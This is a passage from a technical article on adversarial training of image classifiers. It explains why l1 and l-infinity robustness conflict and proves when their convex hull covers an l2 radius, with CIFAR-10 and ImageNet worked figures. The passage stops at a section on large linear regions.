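# Training classifiers on l1 and l-infinity attacks in turn to withstand every lp perturbation between them

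## The problem: robustness in one norm does not carry over to another

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "ship" or "panda". An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier returns the wrong label, though a person would hardly notice the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and they found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under noise that made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong reduced it to zero.

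*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions about the network's shape, convolutional networks (a standard design for images) very probably have adversarial examples even before training, when their weights are still random. The change needed is close to the smallest possible, and a single gradient step finds it.

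### Three ways to measure a change

To the classifier, a picture is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3072. A perturbation is a second list δ of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. Its size depends on the norm:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

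The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the l2 norm is ordinary length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change. In an image of four values, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has an l1 norm of 0.7, an l2 norm of 0.5 and an l-infinity norm of 0.4. If the attacker spreads the same total evenly, changing each value by 0.175, the l1 norm stays at 0.7 but the l2 norm falls to 0.35 and the l-infinity norm to 0.175.

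The lp ball of radius e is the set of all perturbations whose lp norm is at most e. It serves as a threat model, meaning the set of perturbations an attacker may use. The standard radii on CIFAR-10 are e1 = 12, e2 = 0.5 and e-infinity = 8/255, where 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. These budgets buy very different edits:

- In l-infinity, the attacker may shift all 3072 values by eight levels at once, but no value further than that. Such a perturbation has an l1 norm of about 96, eight times the l1 budget.
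- In l1, the attacker may turn four black pixels white. That moves twelve values by 1 each, about 32 times the l-infinity limit.
- In l2, the budget pays for one value moved by 0.5, or for all 3072 moved by a little over two levels.

An l-infinity budget permits tiny changes everywhere, while an l1 budget permits a few large ones. L1 attacks tend to make such large changes, but the budget does not require them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget fixed and capped how far any single value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median 97% of the attacks' successes. Against an undefended network, an l1 attacker can therefore spread the budget thinly and still succeed most of the time.

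### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images and then trains on the attacked versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

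Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the threat model. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label.

The inner maximisation is the attack. With the weights frozen, the training program computes how the loss would respond to each pixel value, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into S if the step has left it. It repeats this several times. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. The outer minimisation is an ordinary training step in which the program holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. For the next batch, the program runs a new attack on the updated network. A ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the network before the pass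 that updates the weights, so adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD approximates the maximum reasonably well in the l-infinity ball, where they ran it.

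If the inner loss is small, no perturbation in S fools the network. The objective has no term for perturbations outside S, so any robustness to them is a by-product.

### How large the failure is

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within one threat model. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks alone. It reached 48.1% robust accuracy in l-infinity and 6.3% in l1. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, repeated this training on the same architecture while comparing optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates). Their model trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard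 optimiser, reached 45.8% in l-infinity and 8.1% in l1.

Both groups also trained in the other two norms. Each pair below gives the 2022 figure and then the 2026 figure, in per cent. The last column, union, is the share of images that survive the attacks in all three norms.

| Trained on | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 84.0 / 78.6 | 48.1 / 45.8 | 59.7 / 58.2 | 6.3 / 8.1 | 6.3 / 8.1 |
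| l2 only | 88.9 / 87.6 | 27.3 / 25.9 | 68.7 / 65.5 | 25.3 / 25.0 | 20.9 / 20.5 |
| l1 only | 85.9 / 84.1 | 22.1 / 17.1 | 64.9 / 59.2 | 59.5 / 53.1 | 22.1 / 17.1 |

Any such comparison depends on the radii, because a large enough l1 radius would make every model look weak in l1. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) stressed this point in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, after running 32 attacks of five types against models trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The l1 row of the table shows that a network of the same size trained on l1 attacks withstands them on 59.5% of images at radius 12. A model can therefore learn to resist l1 attacks at that radius, but the l-infinity model was not trained to do so.

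Unlike the neighbouring columns, the l2 column shows fair accuracy for every model in the table, including the two kinds trained without l2 attacks. Making one model robust to both l1 and l-infinity attacks is harder.

Larger networks and datasets do not solve the problem. In 2022 Croce and Hein also tested a far larger network that other researchers had trained on l-infinity with extra data, among the most robust then available. It scored 65.6% in l-infinity and 8.1% in l1. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 29.8% in l-infinity at a radius of 4/255 and 0.0% in l1 at a radius of 255.

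The evidence is less clear for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Yan and colleagues trained a large one (ViT-L) on l-infinity attacks and measured nearly equal robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 34.3% in l-infinity and 35.0% in l1. But Croce and Hein had tested two smaller l-infinity-trained transformers on ImageNet, and their accuracy fell from 41.7% and 35.6% in l-infinity to 2.7% and 3.1% in l1. The two studies differ in dataset, radii and training recipe. The ViT-L was also more than eleven points less accurate in l-infinity than the small ResNet, so it is a poor basis for trusting transformers in general. These results don't establish whether another l-infinity-trained transformer would be robust in l1, so its l1 accuracy needs to be measured.

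### Why l1 and l-infinity pull apart

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w, so a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. An l-infinity attacker does best by moving every pixel value by the full e-infinity in whichever direction hurts, which changes the score by e-infinity times the sum of the absolute weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this to explain how changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output, because the total grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves any further. An l1 attacker does best by changing the pixels with the largest absolute weights first. If pixel values had no limits, the attacker would put the whole perturbation on the single pixel with the largest absolute weight, changing the score by e1 times that weight.

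To resist l-infinity attacks, a linear classifier needs a small sum of absolute weights, while to resist l1 attacks it needs a small maximum absolute weight. If a classifier has 3072 weights of 0.01, an l-infinity attack at 8/255 can move its score by 0.96, but an l1 attack at radius 12 can move it by only 0.12. If it instead has a weight of 1 on one pixel value and zero on the rest, the l-infinity attack can move the score by only 0.03, but the l1 attack can move it by 1, because the pixel value ranges from 0 to 1. The same rule holds approximately for neural networks, with the gradient of the score with respect to the input taking the place of the weights.

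In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that this trade-off is unavoidable on a toy dataset. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with some fixed probability. Each of the d other features is noise shifted toward the label by a small amount η, which shrinks like 1/√d. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an l1 perturbation of size 1 can erase that feature. A classifier that sums the weak features withstands l1 perturbations up to the order of √d, but an l-infinity perturbation that shifts each feature by 2η can flip its prediction. They proved that with an l-infinity radius of 2η and an l1 radius of 2, every classifier has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing without looking at the input.

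In the same work, the conflict between norms was milder on photographs, and a model could still be robust to both attacks. On CIFAR-10, with smaller radii (4/255 for l-infinity and about 7.8 for l1), a model trained on l-infinity attacks was 71.0% accurate against them but again did much worse against l1 attacks, at 16.4%. A model trained on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image withstood both on 61.1% of images. Without any conflict between the norms, that figure could have been 66.2%, the accuracy of the model trained only on l1 attacks, so the conflict lowered joint accuracy by about five points.

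Shirian and colleagues' experiments partly fit this account. On two transformers trained against l-infinity attacks, one common l1 attack lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap they tried on single-value changes. It needed the large changes that l-infinity training never covers. A second l1 attack lost no more than 5% with a cap of 64/255 on one of those models and 4/255 on the other, so the pattern depends on the attack as well as on the model.

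### Union accuracy, and the task

A real attacker does not announce a norm. The threat model that matters is the union of the three balls, the set of perturbations that lie in at least one of them:

$$\Delta=B_1(e_1)\cup B_2(e_2)\cup B_\infty(e_\infty)$$

Union accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every attack in all the threat models considered. *S2O* (2026), a paper on regularising the weights of robust networks, points out that it can never exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy. It can be lower, however. The l2-trained model of 2022 scored 27.3% in l-infinity and 25.3% in l1 but only 20.9% in the union, because the two attacks defeated partly different images.

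Averaging over norms can hide this weakness, as with the l-infinity model of 2022, which has a mean robust accuracy of 38.0% over the three norms but a union accuracy of 6.3%. Papers also define union accuracy differently, so readers have to check the definition before comparing published figures. *Generalist++* (2025), a paper on trade-offs in adversarial training, defines "union" as the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy. By that definition the same model would score 53.9%, although an l1 attacker defeats it on about 94% of images.

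The task is to train one model with high union accuracy in roughly the time it takes to train for a single norm. Attacking every batch in all three norms gives high union accuracy, but training time grows with the number of norms. Croce and Hein timed one pass through the training set for the ResNet-18 at 151 seconds with l-infinity attacks alone and 466 seconds with all three attacks and training on the worst of them.

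Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, of the University of Tübingen, proposed Extreme norm Adversarial Training (E-AT) in 2022 to close that gap. It attacks each batch in either l1 or l-infinity, chosen at random but favouring the norm in which the model currently makes more errors, and never runs an l2 attack. A pass through the training data takes 160 seconds. Skipping l2 works only if the l2 ball fits inside the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls, which is the smallest convex set that contains both. A theorem gives the largest l2 radius that fits, and at the standard CIFAR-10 settings it is about 0.62, comfortably above the standard l2 radius of 0.5. The theorem guarantees robustness throughout the hull only for linear classifiers, so the network has to behave roughly linearly across the region the attacker can reach. The l1 and l-infinity attacks also have to be strong, because training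 on weak attacks gives no robustness even in the norms it covers.

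## Checking that the l1 and l-infinity radii cover the l2 radius

Training can skip l2 attacks if the square root of e1 times e-infinity is at least e2. Croce and Hein (2019) worked out the geometry behind this condition in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, three years before they built E-AT on it.

### When neither ball contains the other

If one ball contained the other, training on the larger one would be enough. The points of the l1 ball that reach furthest in the l-infinity norm spend the whole budget on a single value, so their l-infinity norm is e1. The l1 ball therefore lies inside the l-infinity ball whenever e1 is at most e-infinity. In the other direction, the corners of the l-infinity ball move all d values by e-infinity and have an l1 norm of d times e-infinity. If e1 is at least that large, the l-infinity ball lies inside the l1 ball.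 Both balls matter only between these limits:

$$e_\infty < e_1 < d\,e_\infty$$

On CIFAR-10, the l1 radius e1 has to lie between 0.031 and 96.4, and the standard value of 12 does. The l2 ball of radius 0.5 also extends beyond both the l1 and l-infinity balls. Changing one value by 0.5 exceeds the l-infinity limit of 0.031, and spreading the same l2 budget evenly over all 3072 values gives an l1 norm of 27.7, which exceeds the l1 limit of 12.

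In high dimension the l-infinity ball contains most of the volume of the l1 ball, but l1 and l-infinity attacks don't land in the shared part. Croce and Hein tested this in 2019 on ordinarily trained networks for four image datasets, using smaller radii than today's. None of the perturbations from their l1 attack lay in the l-infinity ball, and none from their l-infinity attack lay in the l1 ball. Of the l2 perturbations they found on CIFAR-10, 16% lay in the l-infinity ball and none in the l1 ball. Robustness on the two balls alone would not have ruled out the other 84%, which lay outside both.

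### What the union covers

Suppose a classifier withstands every perturbation in the union of the l1 and l-infinity balls, and nothing else is known about it. Its guaranteed robustness in any other lp norm then extends only as far as the largest lp ball inside that union. Proposition 3.1 of the 2019 paper gives the radius of this ball exactly, for d of at least 2 and e1 between the limits above:

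$$r_p^{\text{union}}=\left(e_\infty^{\,p}+\frac{(e_1-e_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\right)^{1/p}$$

The formula comes from finding the smallest perturbation that lies outside both balls. It must change at least one value by more than e-infinity to be outside the l-infinity ball, and its absolute changes must add up to more than e1 to be outside the l1 ball. The smallest change that meets the first requirement moves one value by barely more than e-infinity. That leaves a total of e1 − e-infinity to place on the other d − 1 values. For p above 1, spreading this total evenly gives the smallest lp norm. Shifting more of it onto the first value would raise the norm, because that value is already the largest.

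The limiting point is therefore a perturbation with one entry equal to e-infinity and d − 1 entries equal to (e1 − e-infinity)/(d − 1). It lies on the surface of both balls, and any step directly outward leaves both. On CIFAR-10 it moves one value by eight brightness levels and each of the other 3071 by about one level. Its l2 norm is

$$\sqrt{0.0314^2+\frac{11.97^2}{3071}}\approx 0.218$$

This is less than half the required 0.5. The usual norm inequalities, applied to each ball separately, already guarantee 0.217, so the exact calculation improves on this only slightly.

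The union's l2 radius shrinks as d grows, because the attacker can spread the same l1 total over more values, which adds less to the l2 norm. With the CIFAR-10 radii held fixed, the union's l2 radius would fall from 0.218 for images of 32 by 32 pixels to 0.112 at 64 by 64 and 0.044 at 224 by 224. As d increases further, it approaches e-infinity, about 0.031.

### Why a linear classifier is also safe on the hull

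A linear classifier does better than this because it can't be right on both balls and wrong at a point between them. Write m for the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds a rival's on the unperturbed image. A perturbation δ changes the margin to m + w·δ, where w holds the differences between the two labels' weights. Any point of the convex hull is a weighted average of one point a from the l1 ball and one point b from the l-infinity ball:

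$$\delta=t\,a+(1-t)\,b,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The margin at δ is then the same weighted average of the margins at a and b:

$$m+w\cdot\delta=t\,(m+w\cdot a)+(1-t)\,(m+w\cdot b)$$

If the classifier classifies both a and b correctly, both terms in brackets are positive, and so is their average. With more than two labels, the same calculation applies to each incorrect label.

A linear classifier divides the space of images along a flat boundary, and any half-space that contains both balls also contains their convex hull. The same is true of any convex region, so the argument also works for any classifier whose correctly classified points around the image form a convex region. It fails if the region has a dent that reaches between the balls, and whether a neural network's region has such dents has to be tested by experiment.

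### The covered radius

The covered radius is the radius of the largest lp ball that fits inside the convex hull. Theorem 3.1 of the 2019 paper gives it exactly. For d of at least 2 and e1 strictly between e-infinity and d times e-infinity,

$$r_p=\frac{e_1}{\left(e_1/e_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\right)^{1/q}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{e_1}{e_\infty}-\left\lfloor\frac{e_1}{e_\infty}\right\rfloor,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

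Here α is the fractional part of e1/e-infinity, and q is defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q = 2 for the l2 norm.

Croce and Hein proved the theorem by finding the distance from the centre of the hull to each of its flat faces. A shorter proof uses duality, which describes a convex set by how far it extends in every direction instead of by its points. For each direction w, the set's support function gives the largest value of w·δ over all δ in the set. For a linear classifier with weights w, this value is the most that an attacker restricted to the set can change the score.

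This is e1‖w‖∞ for the l1 ball and e-infinity‖w‖1 for the l-infinity ball. The same pairs of norms appear in *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a paper on the loads at which structures collapse. A linear function on the hull always reaches its maximum at a point of one of the two balls, so the hull's support function is the larger of the two:

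$$h(w)=\max\big(e_1\|w\|_\infty,\; e_\infty\|w\|_1\big)$$

An lp ball of radius r has the support function r‖w‖q. It fits inside the hull exactly when it extends no further than the hull in any direction, that is, when r‖w‖q is at most h(w) for every w. An inequality that interpolates between norms then bounds the q-norm of the weights:

$$\|w\|_q\le\|w\|_1^{1/q}\,\|w\|_\infty^{1/p}$$

For l2 this only says that the sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, which is plain, since each square is at most the largest weight times that entry's own size. By the definition of h, ‖w‖∞ is at most h(w)/e1 and ‖w‖1 is at most h(w)/e-infinity. Substituting both gives

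$$\|w\|_q\le\frac{h(w)}{e_1^{1/p}\,e_\infty^{1/q}}$$

The lp ball therefore fits for any r up to

$$r_p\approx e_1^{1/p}\,e_\infty^{1-1/p},\qquad\text{and for l2}\qquad r_2\approx\sqrt{e_1e_\infty}$$

Any error in the approximation understates the l2 radius covered. The interpolation inequality becomes an equality when all the nonzero weights have the same absolute size, and the two terms in h(w) are then equal if there are exactly k = e1/e-infinity nonzero weights. If k is a whole number, such weights exist and the short form is exact.

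If k is not an integer, the worst weights are 1 for the first ⌊k⌋ values, α for the next and 0 for the rest. To show this, we scale the weights so that h(w) is at most e1. Their absolute values are then at most 1 and their l1 norm is at most k. The q-norm is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the set of weights that meet these two bounds, and the corner with the largest q-norm has the form above, up to signs and order. At that corner, h(w) = e1 and ‖w‖q is the denominator in Theorem 3.1, so the exact formula follows.

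The α terms are there because a pixel value can't be divided. In *The Largest-K-Norm for General Measure Spaces and a DC Reformulation*, Dittrich and Wachsmuth (2024) studied the corresponding set of functions on spaces that can be subdivided without limit, where the set's corners take only the values 0 and 1, with no fraction left over. For images, the α terms make a tiny difference unless k is small. On CIFAR-10, k is 382.5, and the exact l2 radius is 0.6138, compared with 0.6136 from the short form.

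We can see which weights make l2 attacks most troublesome by using linear classifiers that give some pixel values a weight of 0.01 and the others zero. The table lists the largest score change each attack can cause, ignoring for now the limits on pixel values.

| Values with weight 0.01 | l1 attack, radius 12 | l-infinity attack, radius 8/255 | l2 attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
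| 382 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.098 |
| 3072 | 0.120 | 0.964 | 0.277 |

In the middle row, the l2 attack causes 81% as much change as the stronger of the other two attacks, which is the closest it comes in any row. No choice of weights raises this percentage noticeably. At an l2 radius of 0.614, the l2 attack would cause as much change as the stronger attack in that row, and beyond that radius it could fool classifiers that withstand the other two attacks.

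### The hull's advantage over the union

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, d, as long as d is larger than e1/e-infinity. The hull's radius therefore stays the same as images get larger, while the union's radius shrinks. This is why the idea is usable on ImageNet, where images have about fifty times as many values as on CIFAR-10.

For l2, the ratio of the hull's radius to the union's is approximately

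$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)^2/(d-1)}},\qquad k=\frac{e_1}{e_\infty}$$

At k = 1 and k = d, one ball contains the other, so the hull adds nothing and the ratio is 1. Between these values, the ratio peaks at about d^(1/4)/√2 when k = √d. Croce and Hein calculated a peak of about 3.8 for MNIST's handwritten digits (d = 784) and about 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

The standard CIFAR-10 radii are some way from that peak. With e-infinity at 8/255, the peak would need an l1 radius of about 1.7 instead of 12. At the standard radii the hull's l2 radius is 2.8 times the union's. The gain differs for other norms between l1 and l-infinity:

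| Norm | Radius covered by the union | Radius covered by the hull |
|---|---|---|
| l1.5 | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| l2 | 0.218 | 0.614 |
| l4 | 0.036 | 0.139 |

The l2 radius covered by the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls depends only on the product of e1 and e-infinity, so a larger value of one can make up for a smaller value of the other. The pairs (6, 16/255), (12, 8/255) and (24, 4/255) all cover an l2 radius of about 0.61. The union of the two balls covers a radius of 0.12 for the first pair and 0.43 for the last.

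### The radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, e1/e-infinity = 12 × 255/8 = 382.5, so α = 0.5 and

$$r_2=\frac{12}{\sqrt{382.5-0.5+0.25}}=\frac{12}{\sqrt{382.25}}\approx0.614$$

Croce and Hein (2022) print 0.6178 for this expression and later round the radius to 0.62. The formula gives 0.6138, which rounds to 0.61. The error does not affect the conclusion, since both values are well above 0.5.

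For ImageNet, the radii are e-infinity = 4/255, e1 = 255 and e2 = 2. Networks for this dataset commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so d = 150,528. The upper limit on e1 is then about 2361, so neither ball contains the other. Their union covers an l2 radius of only 0.66, while their hull covers √(255 × 4/255) = 2. The exact theorem gives a hull radius about 0.00001 larger.

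The table compares these two cases with two of the smaller settings from the 2019 paper. All radii in the last three columns are l2 radii.

| Setting | e1 | e-infinity | Union covers | Hull covers | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2019 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.037 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 12 | 8/255 | 0.218 | 0.614 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, 2022 | 255 | 4/255 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 2 |

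The union falls short in every row and the hull suffices in every row. This is partly by design. In 2019 Croce and Hein took e-infinity and e2 from earlier work and then chose e1 so that √(e1 × e-infinity) came out slightly above e2. Anyone setting up a new threat model can do the same by rearranging the formula:

$$e_1\ge\frac{e_2^2}{e_\infty}$$

For CIFAR-10 the smallest sufficient l1 radius is about 8.0, so the standard 12 is more than enough. If e1 stays at 12, e-infinity could drop to about 5.3/255 before the check failed. For ImageNet the smallest sufficient l1 radius is 4 × 255/4 = 255, exactly the value in use. Lowering e1 to 200 with the other radii unchanged would reduce the covered l2 radius to 1.77.

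### Testing a single perturbation

The covered radius applies to a whole l2 ball, but we can also check a single perturbation, such as one from an l2 attack that fools the model. If it lies in the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls, a linear classifier that is safe on both balls would have withstood it, so the model failed because it does not behave linearly. If it lies outside the hull, the theorem does not apply to it.

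The test uses the largest-k norm, which adds up the k largest absolute entries of a vector. When k is not a whole number, the next entry counts in part. Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017), in *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning*, define it as

$$\rho_k(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor k\rfloor}|\delta^{(i)}|+(k-\lfloor k\rfloor)\,|\delta^{(\lceil k\rceil)}|$$

where δ^(1), δ^(2) and so on are the entries sorted from the largest absolute value down. They also note its dual norm, max(‖w‖1/k, ‖w‖∞). With k = e1/e-infinity, multiplying this dual norm by e1 gives the support function of the hull. A closed convex set is fully determined by its support function, so the hull consists of exactly those perturbations with

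$$\rho_k(\delta)\le e_1$$

On CIFAR-10 the test is to sort the 3072 absolute changes, add the 382 largest and half of the 383rd, and check that the sum is at most 12. Every perturbation in the l-infinity ball passes, because no value changes by more than 8/255 and the sum is therefore at most 382.5 × 8/255 = 12. Every perturbation in the l1 ball also passes, because all 3072 absolute changes add up to at most 12 and the test counts only some of them.

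The test also gives the covered l2 radius. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the 382 largest entries and half of the next largest is at most √382.25 times the l2 norm of the perturbation. Any perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 12/√382.25, about 0.614, therefore passes the test.

A perturbation could change one value by 0.2 and 700 others by 0.0173 each, which is 51 brightness levels for the first value and about four and a half for each of the others.

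- Its l2 norm is √(0.2² + 700 × 0.0173²) ≈ 0.50, right at the standard l2 radius.
- Its l-infinity norm is 0.2, more than six times the limit of 0.031.
- Its l1 norm is 0.2 + 700 × 0.0173 = 12.31, just over the limit of 12.
- Its largest-k norm is 0.2 + 381.5 × 0.0173 ≈ 6.80, far below 12.

The perturbation lies in neither ball but is well inside the hull, and it could be scaled up by three quarters before leaving the hull. Changing 383 values by 0.033 each gives a sum of 12.6, so that perturbation lies outside the hull. Its l2 norm is 0.65, which is above the covered radius, as it must be for any perturbation outside the hull.

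To write the first perturbation as a weighted average, put the large change in the l1 part and the small changes in the l-infinity part:

$$\delta=0.4\,a+0.6\,b$$

The perturbation a changes only the one value, by 0.5, so its l1 norm is 0.5. The perturbation b changes the 700 values by 0.0288 each, which is within the l-infinity limit of 0.0314. Adding 40% of a to 60% of b gives δ, which changes the one value by 0.2 and each of the 700 values by 0.0173. A linear classifier that classifies the input correctly under both a and b therefore also does so under δ.

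The same kind of split works for every perturbation in the hull. Clipping every entry of δ to the range from −s to s, for some threshold s, gives one part, and whatever was clipped off is the other. In the average, the clipped part's share is s/e-infinity and the remainder's share is its l1 norm divided by e1. If the shares add up to no more than 1, δ is in the hull, with any unused share going to the zero perturbation. Setting s to the 383rd largest absolute entry minimises the total, which is then ρk(δ)/e1. For the example, s is 0.0173, and the shares are 55.1% for the clipped part and 1.5% for the remainder, which together make 6.80/12. The paper on collapsing structures also uses this splitting in its formula for the support function of a "budget" set, which minimises the l1 norm of one part plus a multiple of the l-infinity norm of the other over all ways of dividing a vector in two.

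The hull adds to the l1 ball only perturbations that change at least 383 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Dittrich and Wachsmuth recall a result from optimisation that a vector has at most K nonzero entries exactly when its K largest absolute entries sum to its l1 norm. For a perturbation that changes no more than 382 values, ρk is therefore the l1 norm, and the perturbation lies in the hull only if it already lies in the l1 ball.

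### The missing pixel range

The theorem treats perturbations as unrestricted vectors, but pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. At the corners of the l1 ball of radius 12, a single value changes by 12, which is impossible in an image. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) therefore take the effective l1 threat model to be the intersection of the l1 ball with the range [0,1] in every coordinate. They note that this restriction changes the l1 ball much more than the l2 and l-infinity balls, because its radius is so much larger.

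The attacks used in training have to stay within the range, so they test the model only on the clipped balls. A linear classifier that is safe there is also safe on the hull of the clipped balls, but this can be smaller than the clipped hull. The difference matters when a perturbation pushes a value to the end of its range. Suppose that in the example above the value that changes by 0.2 starts at 0.8, so that it ends at 1. The average 0.4a + 0.6b no longer works, because a would raise this value to 1.3. No other average works either. Neither part can raise the value by more than 0.2, so both would have to raise it by exactly 0.2, which the l-infinity part can't do.

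Because of this gap, a linear classifier can withstand both training attacks and still fail against an l2 perturbation within the standard radius. Suppose raising the bright value reduces the margin by 100 per unit, raising any of the 700 others reduces it by 1 per unit, and the remaining values have no effect. The best l1 attack raises the bright value by 0.2 and spreads the remaining 11.8 over the others, which reduces the margin by at most 31.8. The l-infinity attack reduces it by at most 800 × 8/255 = 25.1, and the l2 perturbation from the example reduces it by 20 + 12.1 = 32.1. If the margin is 32, only the l2 perturbation succeeds. Without the pixel range, the classifier would not be robust in l1, since an attacker could raise the bright value by 12 and reduce the margin by 1200.

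The shortfall can be larger. If the weight on the bright value is 500 and the weight on each of the other 3071 values is 1, a classifier with a margin of 112.1 withstands both clipped attacks but fails at an l2 norm of about 0.30. This example is contrived, and it requires a pixel value that can move only a limited distance in the harmful direction. On a uniformly grey image with every value at 0.5, the hull of the clipped balls still contains the whole l2 ball of radius 0.5. The radius of 0.614 is therefore exact for unrestricted vectors but only a guide for photographs, and it is least reliable where very bright or very dark pixels carry much of the weight.

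## Judging whether the linear argument holds for neural networks

A linear classifier that is robust on the l1 and l-infinity balls is also robust on their convex hull. For neural networks this is a conjecture, which Croce and Hein (2022) expected to hold at least approximately. They had already proved an exact version for networks that behave linearly across both balls, but training a network to behave this way lowers its accuracy a lot. For the networks people normally use, the evidence comes from attacks and is good for l2 perturbations but limited for the rest of the hull.

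### Linear regions, and how one ReLU can break the argument

Most image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes a number on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Each hidden unit applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. For any given image, some units are on, meaning that this sum is positive, and the rest are off. As long as a perturbation doesn't turn any unit on or off, the network's output for each label is an affine function of the pixel values, which means a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights in that function change only when a unit switches, so a ReLU network is piecewise affine.

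The images that share one on-off pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit contributes one flat boundary, where its input is zero, and the region consists of the images on the side of each boundary that matches the pattern. The region is therefore convex, with flat faces.

A single ReLU is enough to break the hull argument. Take the perturbation from the previous section that raises one pixel value by 0.2 and 700 others by 0.0173 each. Let u be the rise in the one value minus 0.19, and let v be the total rise in the 700 others minus 12. Suppose a network computes

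$$\min(u,v)=u-\max(0,\,u-v)$$

and gives the wrong label when the result is positive. This happens only if the one value rises by more than 0.19 and the others rise by more than 12 in total. An l-infinity attack at 8/255 can't manage the first, and an l1 attack with a budget of 12 can't pay for both. The network therefore withstands every perturbation in either ball. But the example perturbation gives u = 0.01 and v = 0.11, so it fools the network at an l2 norm of 0.50, well inside the covered radius of 0.614.

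### The guarantee when both balls fit inside one region

If the l1 and l-infinity balls around an image both lie inside one linear region of the network, their convex hull does too, because the region is convex. The network is then a single linear classifier throughout the hull, so the theorem applies exactly.

Theorem 4.1 of the 2019 paper turns this into a guarantee for each image. The lp distance from an image to a flat boundary is the absolute value of the boundary's linear function at the image, divided by the q-norm of its weights. Croce and Hein compute this distance for every face of the region and for every decision boundary, where a rival label's score equals the correct label's. Let ρ1 be the smallest of these distances in l1 and ρ∞ the smallest in l-infinity. If the network classifies the image correctly, any lp perturbation that changes the label has a norm at least as large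 as the covered-radius formula gives with ρ1 and ρ∞ in place of e1 and e-infinity. For l2 this bound is roughly √(ρ1ρ∞). The distances always meet the formula's condition on the two radii, apart from the limiting cases in which one ball just contains the other, because the l1 distance to a flat boundary is between 1 and d times the l-infinity distance.

In the one-ReLU network, the ReLU switches on the face u = v, which is 11.81 from the unperturbed image in l1 and 11.81/701 ≈ 0.0168 in l-infinity. Both distances are below the radii of 12 and 0.0314, so the face cuts through both balls and the full guarantee of 0.614 no longer holds. The theorem still guarantees an l2 radius of 11.81/√701 ≈ 0.446. The smallest l2 perturbation that changes the network's prediction has a norm of 0.49, slightly above the guaranteed radius.

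### Training for large linear regions

A network with thousands of hidden units has thousands of potential faces, and without special training one of them is likely to lie very close to any image. The 2019 paper therefore adds a regulariser, MMR-Universal, to the ordinary training loss. It penalises faces and decision boundaries that come too close to a training image:

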